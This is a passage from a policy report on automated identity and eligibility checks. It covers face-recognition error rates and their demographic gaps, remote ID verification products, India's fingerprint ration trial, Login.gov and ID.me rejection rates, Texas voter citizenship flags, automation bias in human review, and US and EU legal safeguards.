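Face recognition has become much more accurate. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who leads NIST's tests, described hiding a 2004 portrait of himself among photos of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms searched for it using later pictures and ranked it first, even when given a 2021 license photo or a picture in full profile. This test involved only one man's face, but Grother also reports broad gains. The remaining errors mostly involve very poor photos, long gaps in time, children and injuries. Identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of Americans, are also a problem.

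NIST found in 2019 that most algorithms performed differently for different groups, and despite these gains, recent results still show large gaps in false matches. Grother reported how often one algorithm wrongly matched photos of different men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold for everyone. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for pairs of men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 for pairs born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for pairs born in Ghana. For pairs with one man from Poland and one from Ghana, it was at most about one in a million.

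A Ghanaian-born man could still prove his own identity in a one-to-one check despite the higher false match rate, but it would be about 15 times easier for another man of similar age and origin to pass as him. In a one-to-many search, the higher rate would make him more likely to be mistaken for somebody else.

For its one-to-many results, NIST searched a gallery of about 350,000 people from border crossings with photos from application offices. It divided people by sex and four regions of birth. With one of NIST's example algorithms, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms as East European women, and with another, West African women had about 19 times as many. With a third, no group had more than three times the rate of East European women.

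The make-up of the gallery explains part of this, since people with more lookalikes in the database have more chances to match. The gallery had 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. If false alarms rose in proportion, adjusting for this would leave a gap of roughly 60-fold. The gallery had fewer than half as many West African women as East European women, so the same adjustment would widen their gap from 19-fold to about 50-fold. An agency can avoid much of the disparity by choosing a better algorithm.

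NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false non-matches largely to poor photography instead. For example, there may be too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin, or the camera may be at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. People taking selfies at home lack the fixed cameras and trained staff of an application office.

### Five products tested on people's own phones

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, tested complete products under those home conditions. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people recruited across the country between August 2023 and April 2024. Each participant photographed an identity card and took a selfie for each of five products, in random order. Participants also chose their skin tone from a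 ten-shade scale. The researchers replaced the vendors' names with animal names. They reviewed the cases by hand to exclude fraudulent ones, so they counted every rejection as a mistake.

| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range treated as equitable | Groups outside that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less |
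| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, rejected more |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

Dingo rejected more than a fifth of Black participants and more than a fifth of those with the four darkest skin tones. A product without such a result isn't necessarily fair, because "equitable" here means only that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Badger could have rejected one group 50% more often than average and still qualified. The darkest skin-tone group had only 576 participants, and three more products had rejection rates for that group close to the upper limit.

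The study counted rejections at all stages together, so it can't show how often the face comparison itself failed. GSA's 2025 requirements for Login.gov's face-matching software allow at most 1 false non-match in 100. If the tested products' software met that standard, most rejections came from unreadable documents, failed liveness tests or bad photos, and a better face algorithm alone would make little difference.

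The rates may also be too low, because the researchers left out people who abandoned the study. But they may be too high, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so could not retake a bad photo, as a real applicant might. Fatima and colleagues argue that even a 10% error rate must be compared with the alternatives, which are an office visit or a check of names and numbers that thieves can steal.

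### The fingerprint trial in Jharkhand

Laboratory tests can't show how a failed check affects somebody who depends on the service. India's subsidized food program, which covers about 800 million people, provides better evidence. In the state of Jharkhand, the government began requiring people to scan a fingerprint at the ration shop to confirm their identity through a one-to-one comparison with their Aadhaar record. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 87 of 132 administrative blocks got the requirement first and the rest served as a comparison group.

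In the early 2017 trial, the requirement alone did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that the government sent to shops but cardholders never received. It did cut some people off and raise the cost of collecting rations, especially for vulnerable groups. Leakage did not fall, chiefly because impersonation was not the main problem. In the comparison areas, about 20% of the grain leaked, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake. Some dealers gave genuine customers less than their full ration, which a fingerprint check does not prevent.

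In July 2017, the state also began cutting each dealer's deliveries by the amount of grain that the digital records showed as unsold. In the blocks that had started first, the records showed the average dealer with more than 7.7 tonnes left, about a month's supply, but many dealers had already disposed of it. Deliveries fell by about 38%, and customers bore roughly half of the reduction. In the first month, 1.6 million more people, or 13% of beneficiaries in those blocks, received nothing. The state dropped the policy within four months. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

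In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and several co-authors dispute the first half of that conclusion. They describe the fingerprint requirement as "pain without gain", as an earlier survey of 890 households had also suggested. They point out that the fall in leakage was measured by comparing the same areas before and after the July reform, not by the randomized trial, and that it had mostly faded within three months. Muralidharan and colleagues answer that fingerprint records made the later reform possible, and that the reform might have worked without harming customers if dealers had started with a clean slate. The two sides agree about the randomized result, but neither has tested the claim about a clean slate.

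Drèze also describes how the reform could remove an informal fallback. Before July, a dealer could give rice to a widow whose worn fingerprints wouldn't scan, because he wasn't paying for it. Afterward, an unrecorded sale would reduce his next delivery, so he had a reason to send her away.

The state separately cancelled ration cards that had no linked Aadhaar number, and called them fake. Survey data from the trial showed that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and less educated than others. In a review of a decade of research on biometric checks in Indian welfare, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar listed safeguards first among their five recommendations.

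### Rejections and fallbacks at ID.me and Login.gov

ID.me, a private company, has verified taxpayers' identities for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) since June 2021. In 2022, the IRS commissioner told senators that about 70% of users passed, compared with about 40% under the old system, which relied on personal questions. The new check was stricter but admitted a larger share of users, probably because many genuine taxpayers couldn't answer the old system's questions.

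The remaining 30% could include impostors and people who gave up, so it is not an error rate. ID.me also reports a "true pass rate", which excludes people who abandon the process and people the company considers probable fraudsters, according to GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025). Suppose 1,000 people try, of whom 700 pass, 100 fail a check, 150 give up and 50 look fraudulent. The true pass rate would be 87.5% (700 of 800), although 250 people who did not look fraudulent were not verified.

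GAO also found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for the program, so it had no standard for an acceptable rate. The IRS pays the vendor, ID.me, only for users who pass, which gives the company a reason to reduce false rejections but also to be lenient with doubtful applicants. In reply to GAO, ID.me called for government-wide benchmarks and pointed to its human fallbacks, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds major gaps in IRS biometric ID verification program oversight*. Since 2022, taxpayers have been able to speak to an agent by video instead of taking a selfie.

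Login.gov had more than 180 million accounts by August 2026, according to its *Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026). It began offering selfie checks in October 2024. That month, MeriTalk's *GAO Prods GSA to Address Agency Concerns With Login.gov* reported that 30% to 40% of the Small Business Administration's public users had failed to create an account. Those failures happened before selfie checks were available, so the checks can't explain them. Login.gov does not publish how many people pass or drop out, and its director said in Nextgov's *GSA's identity service on track to meet key standards, program director says* (2024) that the industry has no agreed definition of a "proofing rate". In July 2026, Cruz Cain testified that GSA still had no agreed timetable for fixing the technical problems agencies had reported, including high failure rates.

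People who can't or won't verify online can take an identity document to a post office. For unemployment benefits, however, Login.gov now requires applicants to pass some online checks before they can do this. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Announcement of Enhancements to Identity Verification Services and Funding Opportunity* (2026) therefore told states that the post office no longer counts as a non-digital option, and that they must provide another. Twenty-two states were already using the department's earlier service, and another 25 could join the new one until the end of September 2026.

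California checks most applicants without a selfie. *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification* (2026), from the state's unemployment agency, EDD, reports that software verified about 80% of them within seconds in its first few months. The rest go to ID.me and, if that fails, to staff. The agency reports more than 200,000 verifications, so perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 people needed a further step, but it doesn't say how many genuine claimants were never verified. Some people also leave before a failed check is recorded. In interviews published by Digital Government Hub, benefit applicants described delaying an application or giving up because of the digital identity steps.

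### How much fraud the checks stop

The argument for face and document checks is that checking only names and numbers offers little protection if criminals already have people's personal details, as GAO advises agencies to assume. Thieves used stolen data to claim pandemic benefits on a large scale. Taylor (2024) told the House Ways and Means Committee, in testimony that drew on ID.me's data, that Arizona and California saw notable decreases in fraudulent claims after adopting stronger identity checks early. California's agency says it blocked $125 billion in identity fraud during the pandemic.

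Both sources have an interest in the result, and neither compares similar states chosen at random. California might not have paid the full $125 billion without the identity checks, since other controls might have stopped some of the claims. The state reports 670 convictions and nearly $6 billion recovered. These figures are firmer evidence that the fraud was real, but they don't show how much of it the identity checks prevented.

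Whether a check is worth its mistakes depends heavily on the share of applicants who are impostors. Suppose a million people apply, and a product as good as Marmot rejects 10.5% of the genuine applicants and catches every impostor. If 1% are impostors, it rejects 103,950 genuine applicants and 10,000 impostors, so 91% of the rejections are wrong. If half are impostors, as might happen when gangs file claims in bulk, fewer than 10% of the rejections are wrong. A strict check that made sense in the emergency could do more harm than good in an ordinary year, unless rejected people can quickly try again.

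Face comparison would also be very good at correcting Crosscheck's kind of mistake. If officials had compared license photos for the 8,913 pairs on Iowa's 2012 list that were really two different people, software with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would have wrongly confirmed about one pair. Two people with the same name and birthdate often share an ethnic background, so a rate like the 1 in 1,550 for Ghanaian-born men may be more realistic, which would mean about six wrong confirmations. Election offices generally don't hold voters' photos, but license offices do.

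### AI forgeries and stricter thresholds

In May 2025, GSA disclosed that suspected fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's selfie-level check. Its anti-fraud team found signs of fraud in all of them and expected the attempts to become exponentially more sophisticated. Cruz Cain did not say whether AI-generated images were involved. GSA then sought new software. Biometric Update's *Hacks cause Login.gov to advance digital ID verification through remote proofing* reports that the software must include a liveness test and produce at most 1 false match in 10,000 and at most 1 false non-match in 100.

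Raising the face-match threshold would do little against the most worrying forgeries. If an impostor makes a false license with David Moore's details and their own photo, their selfie will match the license. If they instead use David's real license and an AI-generated video of his face, the video may match better than David's own badly lit selfie. In both cases, a higher threshold would mostly reject genuine applicants. It might help against a morph, a blend of two people's faces that both can use, because a blend resembles each person less closely than a true photo does.

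Preventing fraud therefore depends on the document and liveness checks, which involve the same trade-off. Software that flags images as fake more readily will also reject more genuine people with worn licenses or cheap cameras. Detection also tends to lag behind forgery. Grother reports that software examining a single image can detect morphs made by tools it has trained on, but not reliably those made by new tools. Comparing the suspect image with a trusted live photo works better. The GSA study did not report how well the five products caught fraud, so it can't show whether those that rejected more genuine people were harder to fool.

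Mobile driver's licenses could ease the trade-off. The phone presents data with a cryptographic signature, so a realistic picture of a license would not pass, and applicants don't risk failing because they photographed a document badly. A GSA official quoted by Government Executive (2025) called mobile licenses harder to fake but "not a panacea". About 6% of US adults have neither a driver's license nor a passport. Login.gov is adding mobile licenses and also plans other routes for people who are hard to verify.

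## What happens after a flag: notices, defaults and human review

Someone whose selfie fails an online identity check can sometimes still prove their identity in person. Whether a wrongly flagged voter is excluded also depends on what officials do next. Usually they send a letter, and the voter's registration may depend on answering it.

### Few people answer the letters

US election offices sent 38,803,086 confirmation notices, which ask voters whether they have moved, between the 2022 general election and the month before the 2024 one, according to the EAC's *Errata Note 2024 EAVS* (2026). Voters never returned 68.9% of them, and another 8.5% came back as undeliverable, so at most 22.6% can have produced a reply.

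Failing to answer a notice is weak evidence that a voter has moved. In 2012, Ohio sent notices to about 1.5 million people who had not voted for two years. According to Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), about 60,000 people replied that they had moved, about 235,000 replied that they had not, and more than a million did not answer. Four out of five people who replied therefore still lived at the address. The share was probably lower among those who did not answer, because people who had moved were less likely to get the letter, but Ohio couldn't tell which of them had moved. The Court's majority upheld the state's practice of removing people who neither answered nor voted over the next four years.

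In Wisconsin, more suspected movers later voted at the address ERIC had flagged than had confirmed that address by postcard. Huber and colleagues left people who had replied to the postcard out of their sample, so part of the racial gap they found among those voters may come from differences in who answers official mail.

People often ignore official letters even when the government is offering them money. The economists Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the IRS to write to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier notice (*Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, 2015). About 14% of those who got a letter like the original claimed the money, and a simpler letter raised that to only about 23%.

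A voter who receives a citizenship notice has to provide proof of citizenship, not just a signature. Morse and colleagues cite a survey in which 9% of eligible voters had no easy access to such proof. They also report that replacing a birth certificate can take several weeks, and that women who changed their names when they married may need a marriage certificate as well. These findings describe the whole electorate, but most wrong flags fall on naturalized citizens, who should at least have been given a naturalization certificate.

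Anthony Nel, the South African-born Texan whom SAVE wrongly flagged, had 30 days to reply. He thought the envelope looked like junk mail and missed the deadline while waiting for a new passport, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility*. In Cameron County, on the Mexican border, a relative of one flagged citizen told officials the voter was afraid of meeting federal agents at the county office, The Texas Tribune reported.

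### What officials do when nobody replies

The letters that Oregon and Washington sent to matched voters in 2008 worked much better than ordinary confirmation notices. Replies led the two states to cancel the registrations of 56% of recipients. The rate may have been high because officials wrote only to people in border counties with a match in the neighboring state. Some of the people who didn't reply had probably moved too, so leaving their registrations in place kept outdated entries on the rolls.

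In 2025, Texas counties gave voters flagged by SAVE 30 days to prove their citizenship and cancelled the registrations of those who did not, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Completes Citizenship Verifications in the SAVE Database* (2025). Anyone removed this way could get back on the roll immediately by showing proof of citizenship, even at a polling place.

Texas asked counties to investigate the flags and treat them as "weak matches", unlike a confirmed death record, which allows removal without notice, according to Votebeat's *Hundreds of Texas voters flagged as potential noncitizens may have already proven* (2025). Denton County still cancelled the registrations of everyone who had not answered or whose letter had come back. Of the 70 flagged voters there who had not already declared themselves noncitizens, only 12 (17%) had proved their citizenship.

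The right to reinstatement also depends on local staff knowing about it. Montgomery County, near Houston, removed Mary Howard-Elley, a US citizen, from its voter roll after a citizenship notice and at first refused to restore her. According to ProPublica, the county reinstated her less than two hours after reporters sent it the state's instructions.

The strongest evidence against relying on voters' replies came from the state's own files. In May 2026, the secretary of state's office asked the license agency to check all 2,724 flagged voters. The agency finished about six weeks later, on June 16, after the letters and cancellations. In July the state told counties to reinstate the people whose citizenship it had confirmed, without waiting for them to act, The Texas Tribune reported. *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (Hutzler, 2026) reports that by September,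 Texas had confirmed that at least 578 of the 2,724, or 21%, were citizens. Nobody has published how many of the 578 had lost their registrations.

Other states have chosen different defaults for people flagged by SAVE. Kansas marks the registration as pending and sets the person's ballot aside for review. North Carolina requires a hearing before cancellation. A new Ohio law requires local boards to cancel "promptly". Freda Levenson, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of Ohio, calls this "shoot first and ask questions later". Frank LaRose, Ohio's secretary of state, says it endangers nobody's rights because voters can restore their registration by showing proof.

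### The same 1,000 flags under five rules

Suppose a citizenship check flags 1,000 voters, of whom 220 are citizens, close to the shares found in Texas and by the Bipartisan Policy Center. For illustration, assume that half of the citizens prove their status in time, that a tenth of the 780 noncitizens ask to come off the roll, and that a search of state license records would clear 60% of the citizens before anyone wrote to them.

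| Default rule | Citizens removed | Citizens who must still show proof for their vote to count | Noncitizens still able to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel at once | 220 | 220 | 0 |
| Cancel after 30 days without proof, as in Texas | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Search state records, then apply the 30-day rule | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Keep registered but hold the ballot, as in Kansas | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Leave silent voters alone, as in Oregon and Washington | 0 | 0 | 702 |

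The software makes the same 220 mistakes in every row. Some of the citizens removed would show proof at the polls and vote, so the first column is an upper limit on lost votes.

The results depend heavily on the reply rate. If only 17% of citizens answered, the Texas rule would remove 183 of them instead of 110. Denton's 17% probably understates the reply rate among citizens, because the 70 people it covers may have included noncitizens with no proof to send. Searching records first reduces the harm at any reply rate, and it leaves no additional noncitizens on the roll if the records are correct.

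### The cost of leaving ineligible people on the rolls

The last row of the table shows the main objection to slow removal. If 702 noncitizens stay on the roll, some of them may vote, and officials will have suspected the problem and done nothing. A state also has little reason to run a check if it never acts on the results.

Figures from Texas give a rough idea of the risk of noncitizen voting. *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state referred 117 people for investigation over noncitizen voting. That is about 5.5% of the 2,146 flagged voters whom Texas had not confirmed as citizens. At the same rate, about 38 of the 702 would be suspected of having voted at some point, and the 30-day rule would remove 110 citizens to guard against them.

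Some of the 117 suspects may turn out to be citizens, and investigators can also miss illegal votes. Even so, the numbers are small. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) counts 125 cases that officials had confirmed or referred in Texas and in Maricopa County, Arizona, among more than 20 million registered voters, or about 1 in 160,000. Clerks in at least seven Texas counties, including Denton, had also registered a total of 94 people who stated on the form that they weren't citizens. None of them had voted, The Texas Tribune reported.

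Kansas used the opposite default and refused to register applicants until they produced proof of citizenship. Between 2013 and 2015 this blocked about 31,000 people, more than 99% of them citizens. The state had confirmed 39 cases of noncitizens registering in the previous 14 years. Scott Schwab, who supported the law as a legislator and later became secretary of state, told the Associated Press that it "didn't work out so well".

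The objection is stronger for voters who have moved, because many more registrations are out of date and the evidence is often good. Morse and colleagues propose a shorter procedure when the evidence of a move is stronger. A shorter wait would be reasonable for someone who has just taken out a license in another state, but not for someone flagged only by a match on name and birthdate.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

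Governments often answer complaints about automated checks by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Experiments give mixed evidence on how much protection this offers.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert giving the same advice, but this doesn't show that reviewers catch errors, since people can trust both too much. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants were not, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch childcare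 benefits had made them more careful.

In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination.

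In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge mock defendants. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system made their judgments less accurate, especially when they saw it before forming their own view. An official who receives a list headed "potential noncitizens" likewise sees the computer's answer before reviewing any case.

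Reviewers did better in a real workplace where they had other information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff at a child abuse hotline who used a computer-generated risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when a fault had produced a wrong score, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

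Texas registrars have shown the same pattern with citizenship flags. The share of mistakes they found depended on what else they could look up.

| Where and when | Voters flagged | Confirmed as citizens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bexar County, 2021 | 641 | 109 (17%) | Naturalization ceremonies |
| Travis County, 2021 | 408 | 60 (15%) | Naturalization ceremonies |
| Travis County, 2025 | 97 | 11 (11%) | License records |
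| Denton County, 2025 | 84 | 12 (14%) | Voters' replies |
| Texas, by September 2026 | 2,724 | at least 578 (21%) | License records and county investigations |

The 2021 figures come from the San Antonio Current. All five percentages are minimums because they would miss any citizen who left no trace in the records and didn't reply. License records also have gaps. In Travis County, 26 of the 97 flagged voters had registered at a license office, but the agency had proof of citizenship for only eight of them.

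Counties can also handle the same task very differently. After Texas announced its flawed 2019 list of about 95,000 possible noncitizens, Galveston County had its first 30-day letters ready the next working day, while Williamson County tried to find proof of citizenship before writing to anyone, according to The Texas Tribune (2019). Within days, counties had mailed letters to more than 1,000 voters, many of them by mistake.

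Reviewers also need enough time. A reviewer with less than a minute per case, like the officers who signed notices in West Bengal, can't look anything up and can do little more than approve the list.

### What US law requires before benefits are cut

Congress dealt with this problem for benefits in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act. It covers federal agencies' computer matching of personal records to check eligibility for federal benefits or recover payments. An agency can't stop, reduce or refuse a payment because of a match until it has done the following:

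- independently verified the information, which means investigating the facts of that person's case, such as whether they really had the income and when
- sent the person a notice of what it found and how to contest it
- waited for the response period to end, which is 30 days if the program has not set another

An agency's data integrity board can waive the verification step for limited kinds of data if it is highly confident that the data are accurate. Otherwise, the government must do the checking. Robodebt would have broken this rule because it left people to disprove debts calculated from averaged income.

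The act defines a federal benefit program as one providing payments, grants, loans or similar assistance, so its verification rule does not naturally extend to voter registration. USCIS's instructions for SAVE partly make up for this. If SAVE doesn't confirm that a voter is a citizen, the election office must contact the voter for proof and allow time to correct federal records before making a final decision. But when a search by Social Security number finds no record, Morse and colleagues explain, the office cannot ask USCIS for a manual review. It can only check its typing, try an immigration number it probably doesn't have, or send the voter to the Social Security Administration.

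### The 90-day limit before elections

The NVRA bans systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election, which gives wrongly flagged voters time to correct the error. The ban covers 44 states and Washington, DC, according to *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (Lo, 2026). Voters need that time because corrections can be slow. In Texas, counties received the SAVE list in October 2025, but the state didn't tell them to reinstate the citizens it had found until July 2026.

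Courts disagree about whether the ban protects people flagged as noncitizens. Voting rights groups point out that the text covers "any program" to systematically remove ineligible voters, and that Congress did not list lack of citizenship among the exemptions. The federal appeals court for Florida accepted this argument in *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), a case about the state's 2012 search for noncitizens.

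Republican officials reply that the act protects people who were once validly registered, and that noncitizens never were. They add that the act's general list of permitted grounds for removal doesn't mention citizenship either, so if that list were complete and covered noncitizens, as the other side's reading implies, a state could never remove them. The Florida court avoided this problem by treating the 90-day ban separately. Under its reading, states can still remove noncitizens in bulk earlier in the election cycle, or individually at any time.

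States and voting rights groups also disagree about what counts as systematic. In 2024, Virginia argued that its removals were individual decisions because each began with a person's own answers at a license office. Its opponents said that comparing databases and mailing standard letters was the kind of systematic process Congress had in mind. A federal court ordered the state to stop, but six days before the election the Supreme Court let the removals continue without explaining why.

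The U.S. Supreme Court has since agreed to decide whether a state may run a program to cancel noncitizens' registrations within the 90 days before a federal election. It accepted the Arizona case, *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota* (2026), on June 29. The Court will also decide whether Arizona can require proof of citizenship from people who register with the state's form. It had not ruled by December 4, according to News From The States' *US Supreme Court to weigh last-minute purges of suspected noncitizen voters* (2026).

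If the Court rules for the Republican National Committee, a state with a 30-day response deadline could mail notices five weeks before an election and then, a few days before the polls open, cancel the registrations of voters who haven't replied. A citizen waiting for a replacement document would have to get it by Election Day or rely on a provisional ballot.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. National law can allow such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The rule may still apply when an official signs off on the result. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning,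 a flag that officials almost always follow could itself count as an automated decision.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override it and recognize their own tendency to rely on it too much. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The high-risk list does not include one-to-one identity checks or software that looks for ineligible names on a voter roll.

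The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

The AI Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not cover Crosscheck's comparison of names and birthdates, Georgia's exact match or Robodebt's averaging. The data protection rule on automated decisions applies whatever the technology, so in Europe it would be more useful against errors like theirs.
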